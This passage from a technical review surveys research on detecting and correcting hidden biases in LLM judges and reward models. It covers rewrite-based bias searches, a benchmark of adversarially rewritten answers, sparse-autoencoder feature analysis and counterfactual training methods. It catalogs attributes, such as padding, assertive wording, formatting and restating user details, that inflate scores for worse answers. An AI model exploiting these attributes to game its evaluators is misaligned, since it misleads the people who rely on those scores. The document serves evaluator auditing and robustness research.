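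Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that rewriting had turned some wrong answers into right ones. They had gpt-oss-120b compare the final answers in each pair, and the answers matched in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. Accidental corrections could therefore account for at most about two points of the average rise, and probably less, because the judge would already have chosen some of these answers. That leaves most of the average rise unexplained, but two points is not negligible next to the 4.5-point rise for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

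The second check, on the benchmark RewardBench, was for length. Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to about their original length and ran the judges again.

| Worse answer in each pair | Llama-3.1-8B error rate | Average tokens | Mistral-7B error rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| Rewritten for the discovered biases | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
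| The same, cut short | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |
| Rewritten for length only | 58.5% | 375 | 65.7% | 426 |
| The same, cut short | 24.6% | 175 | 29.9% | 199 |

They conclude that length is not the main cause of the increase, because errors stayed above the original level after cutting. But the average increase shrank by roughly nine-tenths, from about 21 points to 2. Cutting also damages an answer, which may now stop in the middle of a sentence, and it can remove the words that carried the bias. The padded answers were damaged in the same way, so they make a fairer comparison. The discovered biases added 3.3 points more than padding for Llama and 6.2 more for Mistral. Something other than length probably affected the verdicts, but its effect seems to have been a small part of the total on this benchmark. A placebo rewrite of the same length would have measured that effect without cutting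 anything.

### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder benchmark. They made ten biased versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs and kept the 1,341, out of 6,200, that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders. Human annotators then removed 163 pairs in which the two answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, and four of five strong models did no better than chance. The fifth, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, had an error rate of 20.4%.

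These error rates do not show how often the biases mislead a judge in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only pairs that had already fooled another judge. Some pairs may also be hard for reasons unrelated to bias. If Qwen3-32B misjudged a pair before any rewriting, all ten versions could easily pass the filter. Lai and colleagues say they verified by hand that bias had caused the misjudgments, but the procedure they describe checks whether the answers are correct and different. Running the same models on the original version of each of the 1,178 pairs would separate errors caused by bias from errors with other causes.

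Training results give some independent evidence that the rewrites are useful. Lai and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on ordinary preference data, and its error rate on RewardBench rose from 14.3% to 20.6%. Training on the same data with the rejected answers rewritten to appeal to the discovered biases instead lowered the error rate from 14.3% to 13.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was 21.5% before training, 23.2% after training on the ordinary data and 20.3% after training on the rewritten data.

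### Attributes that the reasoning leaves out

People who want to know why a judge reached a verdict often read its reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for attributes that change a model's decision but that the model does not give as a reason. They tested seven models on decisions about whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. The format resembles that of a judge that reads an answer, writes its reasoning and then passes or fails it, though none of the models graded answers.

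OpenAI's o3 proposes the attributes after reading only 30 applications, without seeing any decisions. GPT-4.1-mini then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the attribute and one that removes it. Another model checks whether the versions differ in other ways, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes.

Let D⁺ be the number of applications that the model accepts only with the attribute, and D⁻ the number that it accepts only without it. The search uses McNemar's test, which in its simplest form calculates

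(D⁺ − D⁻)² / (D⁺ + D⁻).

Applications that receive the same decision in both versions do not count. If an edit flips decisions equally often in both directions, the result is zero, however many flips there are.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, a net change of about 92 decisions over 2,500 applications. The reported p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ implies about 350 flips, roughly 220 toward the minority religion and 130 the other way. Since rewording alone can flip many decisions, this imbalance is better evidence of bias than the number of flips, though a placebo would still help.

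To save money, the search tests attributes in stages. It begins with 200 applications and doubles the sample each time. Repeated testing gives chance more opportunities, so the early thresholds are very strict. If α′ is the threshold after the Bonferroni correction and t is the fraction of the data used so far, the threshold at that stage is

2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard errors that α′ requires. With 50 attributes, α′ is 0.001 and z is 3.29. An attribute would need an effect of 6.6 standard errors to pass with a quarter of the data, 4.7 with half and 3.3 with all of it. The search also drops an attribute early if it has less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Together, these rules saved about a third of the cost.

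An attribute counts as an "unverbalized" bias if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of those responses. In one example, Claude rejected one version of an application, saying the applicant's debt was too high, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same debt.

The search found that five of the seven models favored women in hiring, five favored women in loan decisions, and five favored job candidates with names that sound Black. Earlier researchers had found gender and race biases by hand on the same hiring data, so these results are mainly a check on the method. The search also found new biases. QwQ-32B favored job candidates who speak Spanish, two Gemma models favored loan applications in a formal tone, and three models favored loan applicants with good English. The effects in the three tasks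 were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect and leave it to the user to decide which effects are wrong.

Effects of this size are detectable only because each application serves as its own control. If half of 1,336 job candidates get an interview, a comparison that ignores the pairing has a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, which is larger than most of the effects in hiring. All the reported biases passed a corrected significance test, but a third of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, possibly because the intervals were calculated without the pairing.

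The rule about reasoning makes the search a poor measure of how biased a model is. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases, largely because it talks about demographic details more openly than the other models. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. An audit of judges would do better to report the result of this rule separately than to use it as a filter, because a judge that openly gives an answer's length as its reason for preferring it still has a length bias.

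### Starting from human disagreement

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) presents HUB-J, a method that looks for possible biases in cases where a judge and people prefer different answers. It then measures each suspected bias on cases where they agree, by editing the input to introduce the suspected factor and recording how the judge's decision shifts. For example, if adding citations to the losing answer makes it win, the citations have reversed a verdict that people agreed with.

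With this separation, each bias is tested on different cases from those that suggested it, and each test starts from a verdict that was right by human standards. HUB-J then fits a regression to estimate the effect of each bias and subtracts that effect from new verdicts, so the judge needs no further training. The paper reports that this correction reduced the number of decisions that flip because of bias, and that the method found both known and new biases.

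The search can also miss biases that people share with the judge. If both favor long answers, there will be few disagreements between them to suggest a length bias. This could happen in practice, because voters on Chatbot Arena tend to prefer longer answers.

### Training a model to explain rewards

All these searches start from scratch for each evaluator, and most of their proposals fail. He et al. trained a model, RewardExplainer, to make better proposals. It reads a prompt and two answers, then describes behaviors that may have led a reward model to score one answer higher.

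GPT-4o first wrote example explanations for 4,825 pairs, and He and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on them. This model then proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. A rewriter tested each explanation by adding the behavior described to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the score. Further training made the model more likely to produce explanations that passed both tests and less likely to produce the others.

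This feedback improved the explanations written by a trained copy of Qwen3-4B. For the reward model FsfairX, 32.3% of them passed both tests before this second stage and 48.4% did afterward, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o, which had taught the Qwen model. The second stage also improved explanations for the other two reward models.

Passing both tests on one pair of answers is still modest evidence. An edit that has no real effect but moves the score up or down at random has about a one in four chance of passing both. He et al. tested their average success rates for significance, but a single explanation passes if both score changes are in the right direction, however small.

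To look for biases, they generated explanations for 50 pairs and kept those that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results. For a Mistral-based reward model, this left six:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or polished wording
- restating the user's own details
- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
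- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Several of these biases already had names. GPT-4o wrote the training explanations from a prompt that listed possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence. About a fifth of the training pairs also came from datasets built to show known kinds of reward hacking. The model could propose anything, but its training favored familiar answers. Restating the user's details and broadening the topic are less obvious suggestions, and both are specific enough to test on a larger sample.

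He and colleagues then used the discovered biases to retrain three reward models. GPT-4o rewrote rejected answers to include one of the biases, and a second check kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer was still better. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same total amount of ordinary data. Each cell of the table gives accuracy before retraining, after retraining on ordinary data, and after retraining on the mixture.

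| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they accounted for most of the gain in the first two models. For Skywork-V2, they added only 0.3 points on JudgeBiasBench and 0.4 on RewardHackBench. General accuracy on JudgeBench changed by less than two points in every case.

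JudgeBiasBench comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) and covers 12 named biases, including length, authority and sycophancy. Better scores on this benchmark show either that the discovered biases overlap with known ones or that resistance to one bias carries over to others. They cannot show whether retraining also removed a bias outside the list.

### How the five searches compare

| Search | What proposes attributes | What tests them | What counts as correct | How it limits false alarms |
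|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A model that sees answers and their rewards, followed by mutation | Small edits by three rewriters | The preference of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a final check by hand | New prompts, Bonferroni correction, agreement of two rewriters |
| Lai and colleagues | A teacher model that reads the judge's explanations of its mistakes | Rewrites of wrong answers | Known correct answers | The error rate must rise, by any amount |
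| Arcuschin and colleagues | o3, after reading 30 applications | Two versions of each application | No standard, since any one-sided effect counts | McNemar's test with Bonferroni correction, and a check for other changes |
| *Auditing the Judge* | Cases where the judge and people disagree | Edits to cases where they agree | Human preferences | Separate cases for proposing and measuring |
| He and colleagues | A model trained on the results of earlier edits | Adding and removing the behavior | Human preferences | Both edits must move the score as predicted |

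What a proposer sees limits what it can find. o3 saw no decisions, so it could suggest only attributes that seemed likely to matter, such as gender or tone. A teacher that reads explanations will mostly find reasons that a judge can state. Neither would probably find triple spaces, which look irrelevant and which no judge would give as a reason. The search by Wang and colleagues found them because it worked from answers and rewards and kept varying attributes that did not yet look promising.

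Proposing biases loosely also works well when strict tests follow. An auditor could validate all 48 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's accepted biases as Wang and colleagues do, with new prompts, several rewriters and a correction for 48 tests. The number that survived would be a much better estimate of how many real biases the search had found.

An open-ended search does not replace a checklist of known biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested Skywork-V2-8B on such biases and found it highly susceptible to several, so an auditor who ran only the search on that model could miss problems that a standard test would catch.

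## Can unnamed biases be read from preference data or internal features?

Wang and colleagues used a language model to propose attributes that an evaluator might favor. Another approach is to find the recurring differences between answers statistically and use a language model only to name them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that turns a long list of numbers into features, most of which are zero for any given input.

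### From answers to named features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to study which answers people prefer. They start with an embedding model, which converts each answer into 1,536 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each pair of answers they subtract one embedding from the other:

e = e_A − e_B.

The result describes how the answers differ, but nobody can read it. An encoder turns it into 32 features and sets all but the largest to zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild e from what is left:

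z = largest entries of (We + b), ê = Vz.

Training at this stage adjusts W, b and V to bring ê close to e, without using the verdicts. Only about four of the 32 features stay active for a typical pair, which favors features that capture differences found in many pairs. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of the feature and negative when B has more.

A language model names each feature by reading five answer pairs for which the feature's value is large and describing what separates the answers. A second model then reads 300 new pairs and decides which answer in each fits the description better. Movva and colleagues generate five descriptions per feature and keep the one whose ratings correlate best with the feature's values. They discard the feature if that correlation is not significant after a Bonferroni correction. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features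 passed. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, an average of 4.9 passed.

A label can pass this test and still miss much of what a feature responds to. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which corresponds to 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33, or about 11% of the variation. This is low partly because the second model can answer only "A", "B" or "neither".

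### From features to preferences

The next step is a regression for each feature:

log-odds that A wins = α + βz + γ × (difference in length).

Movva and colleagues convert the result into a change in win rate, which is how much more often A wins when A has more of the feature than when B does, at the same difference in length. A change of 30 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins roughly 65% of the time and loses 35%.

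In Chatbot Arena votes, a response gained 19 points for Markdown formatting and lost 31 for refusing the request. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and voters chose the answer that complied. By contrast, annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. An auditor who measures an AI judge against human votes therefore has to consider who the voters were.

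The features predicted preferences with an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of its advantage over chance. They also overlapped with the reasons people gave. Of 5,000 written explanations, 60% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

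Movva and colleagues then used the refusal feature to repair the Arena data. They reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere.

### What three judges preferred

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied this method to AI judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash compared 27,734 pairs of answers from three human preference datasets. The researchers removed questions with an objectively correct answer, because embeddings capture little information about correctness. The judges agreed with people on about 70% of the pairs and with each other on about 82%.

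They compared several ways of finding 32 features. The supervised methods first train a network to predict the judge's verdicts from the question and the answers, then extract features from that network. The last column gives the AUC for predicting verdicts, across the three judges.

| Method | Features with a valid label | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the embedding difference | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
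| Sparse autoencoder on the embedding difference | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Supervised principal components | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Supervised sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The readable features captured only 35% to 47% of the supervised methods' advantage over chance. The supervised network also takes the question as input, which explains some of the gap. Even so, much of what predicts these judges' verdicts has no label yet and could include an unnamed bias.

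The judges differed from people on several of the 18 labeled features. Claude and GPT-5.1 were about six points less favorable than people to answers that fulfilled harmful requests instead of refusing. All three judges favored answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. People and judges both preferred answers about emotions, empathy or spirituality to answers about personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was at least seven points stronger.

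GPT-5.1 also chose answers by OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active, and Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains some of the gap. Because GPT-5.1 chooses refusals more often than people do, this explanation works only if the OpenAI answer was usually the refusal. The quarter also has to be compared with a baseline, since four of 32 features are active per pair and the average feature is therefore active in an eighth of all pairs.

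For specialized subjects, GPT-5.1 judged 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments on academic and legal questions. It favored longer and more formal academic advice, while Reddit users favored short, informal comments. On legal questions, it was more cautious than the users about lawsuits and surveillance equipment, and it strongly disfavored automated comments that pointed to outside resources, though users rated those comments highly.

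GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing every verdict would have produced about 70% agreement. GPT-5.1 and Reddit users may have opposite preferences, and Movva and colleagues also found that Reddit users like informality. But reversed labels in the data would produce the same figure, so it would be worth checking a few dozen pairs by hand before relying on these differences.

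### A feature is a suspect

Suppose a judge always picks the answer that covers more of the question. If answers with specific numbers cover more in 65% of pairs, the feature "includes specific numbers" will show a 30-point effect, even though adding a number to an answer wouldn't change the judge's choice. Controlling for length doesn't help if the answers are equally long. Wedgwood and colleagues describe their estimates as holding the other features constant, but the formula they give controls only for length, so the estimate for one feature can include the effects of others that occur with it.

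Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. This was surprising because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so the annotators may have been rejecting digressions rather than sustainability itself. The correlation is still a useful warning about the data, because a reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

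A tester can determine what an evaluator responds to by adding the labeled attribute to an answer and comparing its score with that of a placebo rewrite. For sustainability, the placebo could be an equally irrelevant sentence about parking. If both sentences lower the score by the same amount, the cause is irrelevance. If the sustainability sentence lowers the score more, and still lowers it when the user asked for green options, the evaluator penalizes the topic itself.

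The tester should also run the edited answer through the autoencoder. If the edit adds what the label describes but the feature's value doesn't change, the label is wrong, and the test doesn't show whether the feature affects the verdict. If the value rises and the verdict stays the same, the feature was probably only correlated with the cause. Wedgwood and colleagues made no edits of this kind, so the differences they report between judges and people are still hypotheses.

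A feature's label can mislead even when the correlation is sound. One legal feature's label describes detailed, context-specific advice "beyond simply telling the user to contact the police". GPT-5.1 favored this feature about 16 points more than Reddit users did, and the paper's summary treats this as part of a bias against advice to take steps such as calling the police. But GPT-5.1 may just prefer detailed advice to a one-line reply. Adding "call the police" to an already detailed answer would distinguish between the two explanations.

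Wedgwood and colleagues also validated their labels on pairs with large feature values, but estimated effects from every pair where the feature was active. The labels may therefore describe pairs with smaller values poorly. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling validation pairs from all cases where the feature was active.

### Features inside a reward model

These features come from embeddings that the judge never uses, so deleting one cannot change its verdict. Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to a reward model's own hidden states, where deleting a feature can change the score. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers, each once in Markdown and once in plain text. They looked for features that were consistently more active for Markdown and set the top ten to zero while the reward model scored answers. Accuracy on the hard part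 of RM-Bench, where the better answer has plainer formatting, rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

Deleting a feature intervenes on the feature itself, but the test needs a control because an autoencoder never rebuilds a hidden state perfectly. In the layers that Sun and colleagues used, substituting the rebuilt state changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points before they deleted anything. The effect of a feature is therefore the difference in reward between the rebuilt state with the feature and the rebuilt state without it.

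Labels for internal features can be imprecise too. *SparseRM* (2025) takes its labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features. One feature it links to judging whether a statement is correct is labeled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". That feature might respond to false statements, or to a playful tone that false statements in the dataset happen to share.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) reduce this ambiguity in *BIASREDUCER* by deciding in advance what some features should mean. They reserve one feature each for length, verbosity, formatting, use of emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Training rewards each feature for tracking a measurement of its attribute, such as word count. For most attributes, it also rewards the feature for changing in the expected direction when a rewriter adds or removes the attribute.

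They then edit only the reward model's final layer, a list of weights w that turns the hidden state h into a score. For each attribute they calculate C, the covariance between h and the attribute's feature across ordinary answers, and change the weights to

w′ = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C.

At λ = 1, the edit removes all the score's dependence on the direction C. For each attribute, the method uses the λ that changes scores most without reducing accuracy too much on held-out preference data. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, without using human preferences for the new data. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models, with fine-tuning on extra preference pairs for comparison.

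| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuning | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict is less impressive than it looks because Liu and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. RM-Bench-Hard similarly favors plain answers, so neither benchmark would reveal an overcorrection toward short, plain answers.

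Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two small models against the original and edited versions of a Mistral-based reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the results. With the edited version, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality score was 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B's answers also got shorter, with almost no change in quality. Sycophancy fell in both models.

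The most informative evidence on unnamed biases comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared their features with those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same data without assigned meanings. They took the ordinary feature that best matched each attribute and found an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.55 for their own features. If an ordinary autoencoder represents length and confidence this poorly, it may also fail to isolate a bias that nobody has thought of.

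Reading an attribute and removing its influence are also different problems. Editing along the decoder's direction for each feature raised accuracy by only about half a point on each benchmark, compared with 6 to 16 points for a single edit along C. Because C is a covariance, if longer answers in the data are also better, the direction for length will include some quality, and the edit will remove some of that too. The accuracy limit on held-out data restricts this damage but doesn't rule it out.

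### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma models. Scoring every token let the researchers avoid both guesses and learned features.

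The rankings differed widely. A small Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" near the top, as well as "sonder", the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. Both gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. In a related test on about 7,500 people, things and concepts, visitors to a ranking website ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked the term 6,591st on average. The visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. Christian and colleagues suspect that these terms appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of training data meant to make models harmless.

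Reward models also tended to give common words higher scores. This held for eight of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest" thing, all ten for the "best" and seven for the "worst". After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect was significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst", so the evidence is strongest for the negative question. It is still a correlation, because nobody can make a word more common while keeping its meaning fixed. Comparing close synonyms, such as "joy" and "felicity", would be closer to an intervention.

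Exhaustive scoring cannot miss a high-scoring token, but a person still has to find the pattern in the scores. Christian and colleagues found the frequency effect because they thought to compare the scores with a list of word frequencies. The method is already impractical for two-token answers, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion of them. A preference found in one-word answers may also disappear in a full paragraph.

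### Features or guesses?

Movva and colleagues compared their features with Inverse Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that might explain them. They took the top ten features and the top ten principles on each of five datasets, for 50 of each. After controlling for length and for the others in the same set, 43 features and 28 principles significantly predicted preferences. With both sets in one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, so each set added predictive information that the other lacked.

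The proposed principles were usually broad, such as answering with creativity and clarity. They missed the Arena voters' preferences for unsafe answers and Markdown, and the penalty for sustainability. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, eight principles remained significant in the joint regression, compared with only four features. Features seem most useful for finding preferences specific to one dataset, which a language model might not propose.

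Wang and colleagues had less success when they first tried to find faults in a reward model this way than when they searched with rewrites. One likely reason is that a feature can only reflect differences already in the data. If both answers in every pair open by restating the question, no feature will show whether the evaluator favors that opening.

The triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found would probably have been missed for the same reason. Even if a few answers had contained them, extra spaces might barely change an embedding built to represent meaning.

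## Can stating only what should matter cover biases no one has named?

Nobody can list every irrelevant attribute of an answer, but the qualities that make an answer good are fewer and easier to name. Developers can therefore specify those qualities and treat every other difference between two answers as irrelevant. If the specification is right, it covers length, bold text, triple spaces and any other irrelevant attribute, including those nobody has thought of.

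### Altered pairs as tests and as training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered copies of examples to a dataset to break the correlation between features that should matter and features that should not. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of training pairs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that a reward model can then reach 80% accuracy just by counting words. That shortcut stops working if developers add pairs in which the longer answer is worse, and pairs labeled as ties in which only the length differs.

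A developer can use the same pairs to test an evaluator, by comparing its verdicts with the labels, or to train it, by penalizing verdicts that differ from the labels. One set of pairs cannot do both well, because an evaluator trained on padded answers will probably pass a test made of padded answers, even if it still rewards invented citations. The best evidence about unnamed biases therefore comes from kinds of alteration that were absent from training.

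Lai et al. and He et al. retrained models on pairs that targeted the biases their searches had found. RRM and its successors are meant to work without a list of known biases.

### Mixing answers across prompts

In the causal diagram for RRM ("robust reward model"), the prompt and the two answers together determine a quality signal, which is how much better one answer serves the prompt. The two answers alone determine an artifact signal, which includes length, format and stock phrases. An arrow runs from the quality signal to the preference label, and there may be a second arrow from the artifact signal to the label. If better answers are always longer, the two signals move together, and ordinary data fit the diagram equally well with or without the second arrow.

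To separate the signals, Liu and colleagues pair answers with the wrong prompts. An answer moved to another prompt keeps its length and formatting but loses its relevance. The method adds four answers, taken from two other randomly chosen prompts, to each prompt's original two. It counts each original answer as better than any added one, even if people had rejected the original, and counts any two added answers as a tie. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 wins and 6 ties, or 14 new pairs per prompt.

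Every answer wins four of the new pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. So on average, no attribute that stays with an answer across prompts can predict the winner in the new pairs, whether or not anyone has named it. But the original pairs stay in the data, so the old correlation weakens without vanishing. In the training data for RRM, the longer answer won about 60% of the original pairs. If it wins half of the eight new ones, it wins 51% overall.

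Filtering then shifts the balance further. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. An artifact had probably misled the model on many of these pairs. In the final 2.4 million examples, preferred answers were shorter on average than rejected ones.

The reward model reads both answers together and gives a probability p that the first is better. The target t is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. The usual loss for such targets is

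−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p),

which is lowest for a tie when p = ½.

With RRM, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, with a gain of 14 points on hard chat questions and a loss of four on reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained a chat model on each reward model's preferences. The chat model trained on RRM's preferences had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for the other, and its answers averaged 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Leaving out the ties changed that win rate by less than a point, so nearly all of the gain came from the pairs that matched a prompt's own answer with a foreign one.

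The wrong-prompt pairs could also be used to test for bias without guessing beforehand what the bias is. If an evaluator is shown two answers about global warming under a request for a pancake recipe and consistently prefers one of them, its preference comes from something other than fit to the prompt.

### Naming what makes an answer good

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues explicitly name the qualities that should matter, which RRM does not do. In their diagram, an answer has a few causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, and many spurious ones, most of them unknown. Only the question and the causal attributes have arrows to the true reward. The two kinds of attribute can still be correlated, because a model's habits affect both.

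Their method, Crome, first has Gemini 2.0 Flash read a question with its two answers and name five qualities that should decide the grade. For each quality, Gemini writes a worse version of the preferred answer and a better version of the rejected one, trying to change nothing else. The better version always gets the winning label. For neutral pairs, the researchers put two answers to the same question under an unrelated question and label them a tie. They also tried paraphrases as neutral pairs, but rewriting an answer can change its content by accident.

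If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a pair with a winner is −log σ(Δ), with the winner's score first. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points. Training minimizes the sum of both kinds of loss.

The table gives accuracy for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. The benchmark reWordBench edits RewardBench in ways that should not change which answer is better. In the last row, Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, replaces Gemini as the writer.

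| Training data | RewardBench | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |
| Crome, weaker writer | 85.2% | 83.5% | 91.1% | 67.9% |

With the weaker writer, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 to 3.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method matters as well as what the writer model had learned. That is plausible, but the drop suggests that much of the original gain came from what Gemini had learned about good answers. A useful control would be to have Gemini improve and worsen the same answers without naming any quality to change.

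### One question, both constructions

Srivastava and colleagues work through the question "Can you provide a table showing two potential causes for global warming?" The preferred answer is a table that explains how each cause leads to warming. The rejected answer is a less detailed table that refers the reader to a missing "Table 1". Gemini's five qualities are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. For RRM, suppose the two other prompts ask for a pancake recipe and a cover letter.

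| Method | Question shown | Pair | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Global warming | Preferred and rejected answers | Preferred answer wins |
| RRM | Global warming | Preferred answer and a recipe or letter (4 pairs) | Preferred answer wins |
| RRM | Global warming | Rejected answer and a recipe or letter (4 pairs) | Rejected answer wins |
| RRM | Global warming | Two of the recipes and letters (6 pairs) | Tie |
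| Crome | Global warming | Preferred answer and a copy with one quality made worse (5 pairs) | Original wins |
| Crome | Global warming | Rejected answer and a copy with one quality improved (4 pairs) | Improved copy wins |
| Crome | Pancake recipe | Preferred and rejected answers about global warming | Tie |
| Crome | Pancake recipe | Preferred answer about global warming and one of its worse copies | Tie |

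An automatic check rejected the copy improved for conciseness, leaving only four improved copies. Both methods then filter out most pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right.

Format belongs on the list here because the user asked for a table. It would not belong on every list, so it helps that Gemini writes a new one for each question.

The copies also contain unintended changes. The copy with less clarity omits the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat, so it is also shorter and less complete. The copy that should only be wordier contradicts itself, because cleared land reflects less sunlight in one place and the sunlight "is reflected back" in another. The automatic check passed both copies. The ties under the pancake question are supposed to teach the reward model to ignore whatever changed along with the named quality.

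### Gaps in the coverage

A specification can leave out something that matters, as RRM's leaves out safety by counting only an answer's fit to the prompt. RRM therefore ranks a dangerous answer that people rejected above a harmless answer to a different prompt, and it treats two answers to other prompts as tied even if only one is safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest filtering out such pairs. Their 9B model still gained five points on safety, but the version that Srivastava and colleagues trained lost three. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also retrained RRM, and safety accuracy fell by nine points for a 9B model and 14 for a 2B model. They had to adapt the ties to a different type of reward model, which may explain part of the drop.

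Crome's ties have the same flaw, but its quality pairs seem to make up for it on RewardBench. In a harder test, Srivastava and colleagues sampled several answers to harmful prompts and had each reward model choose the best one. Crome's choice was harmful 32% of the time with two answers to choose from and 39% with 32 answers, while RRM reached 42%.

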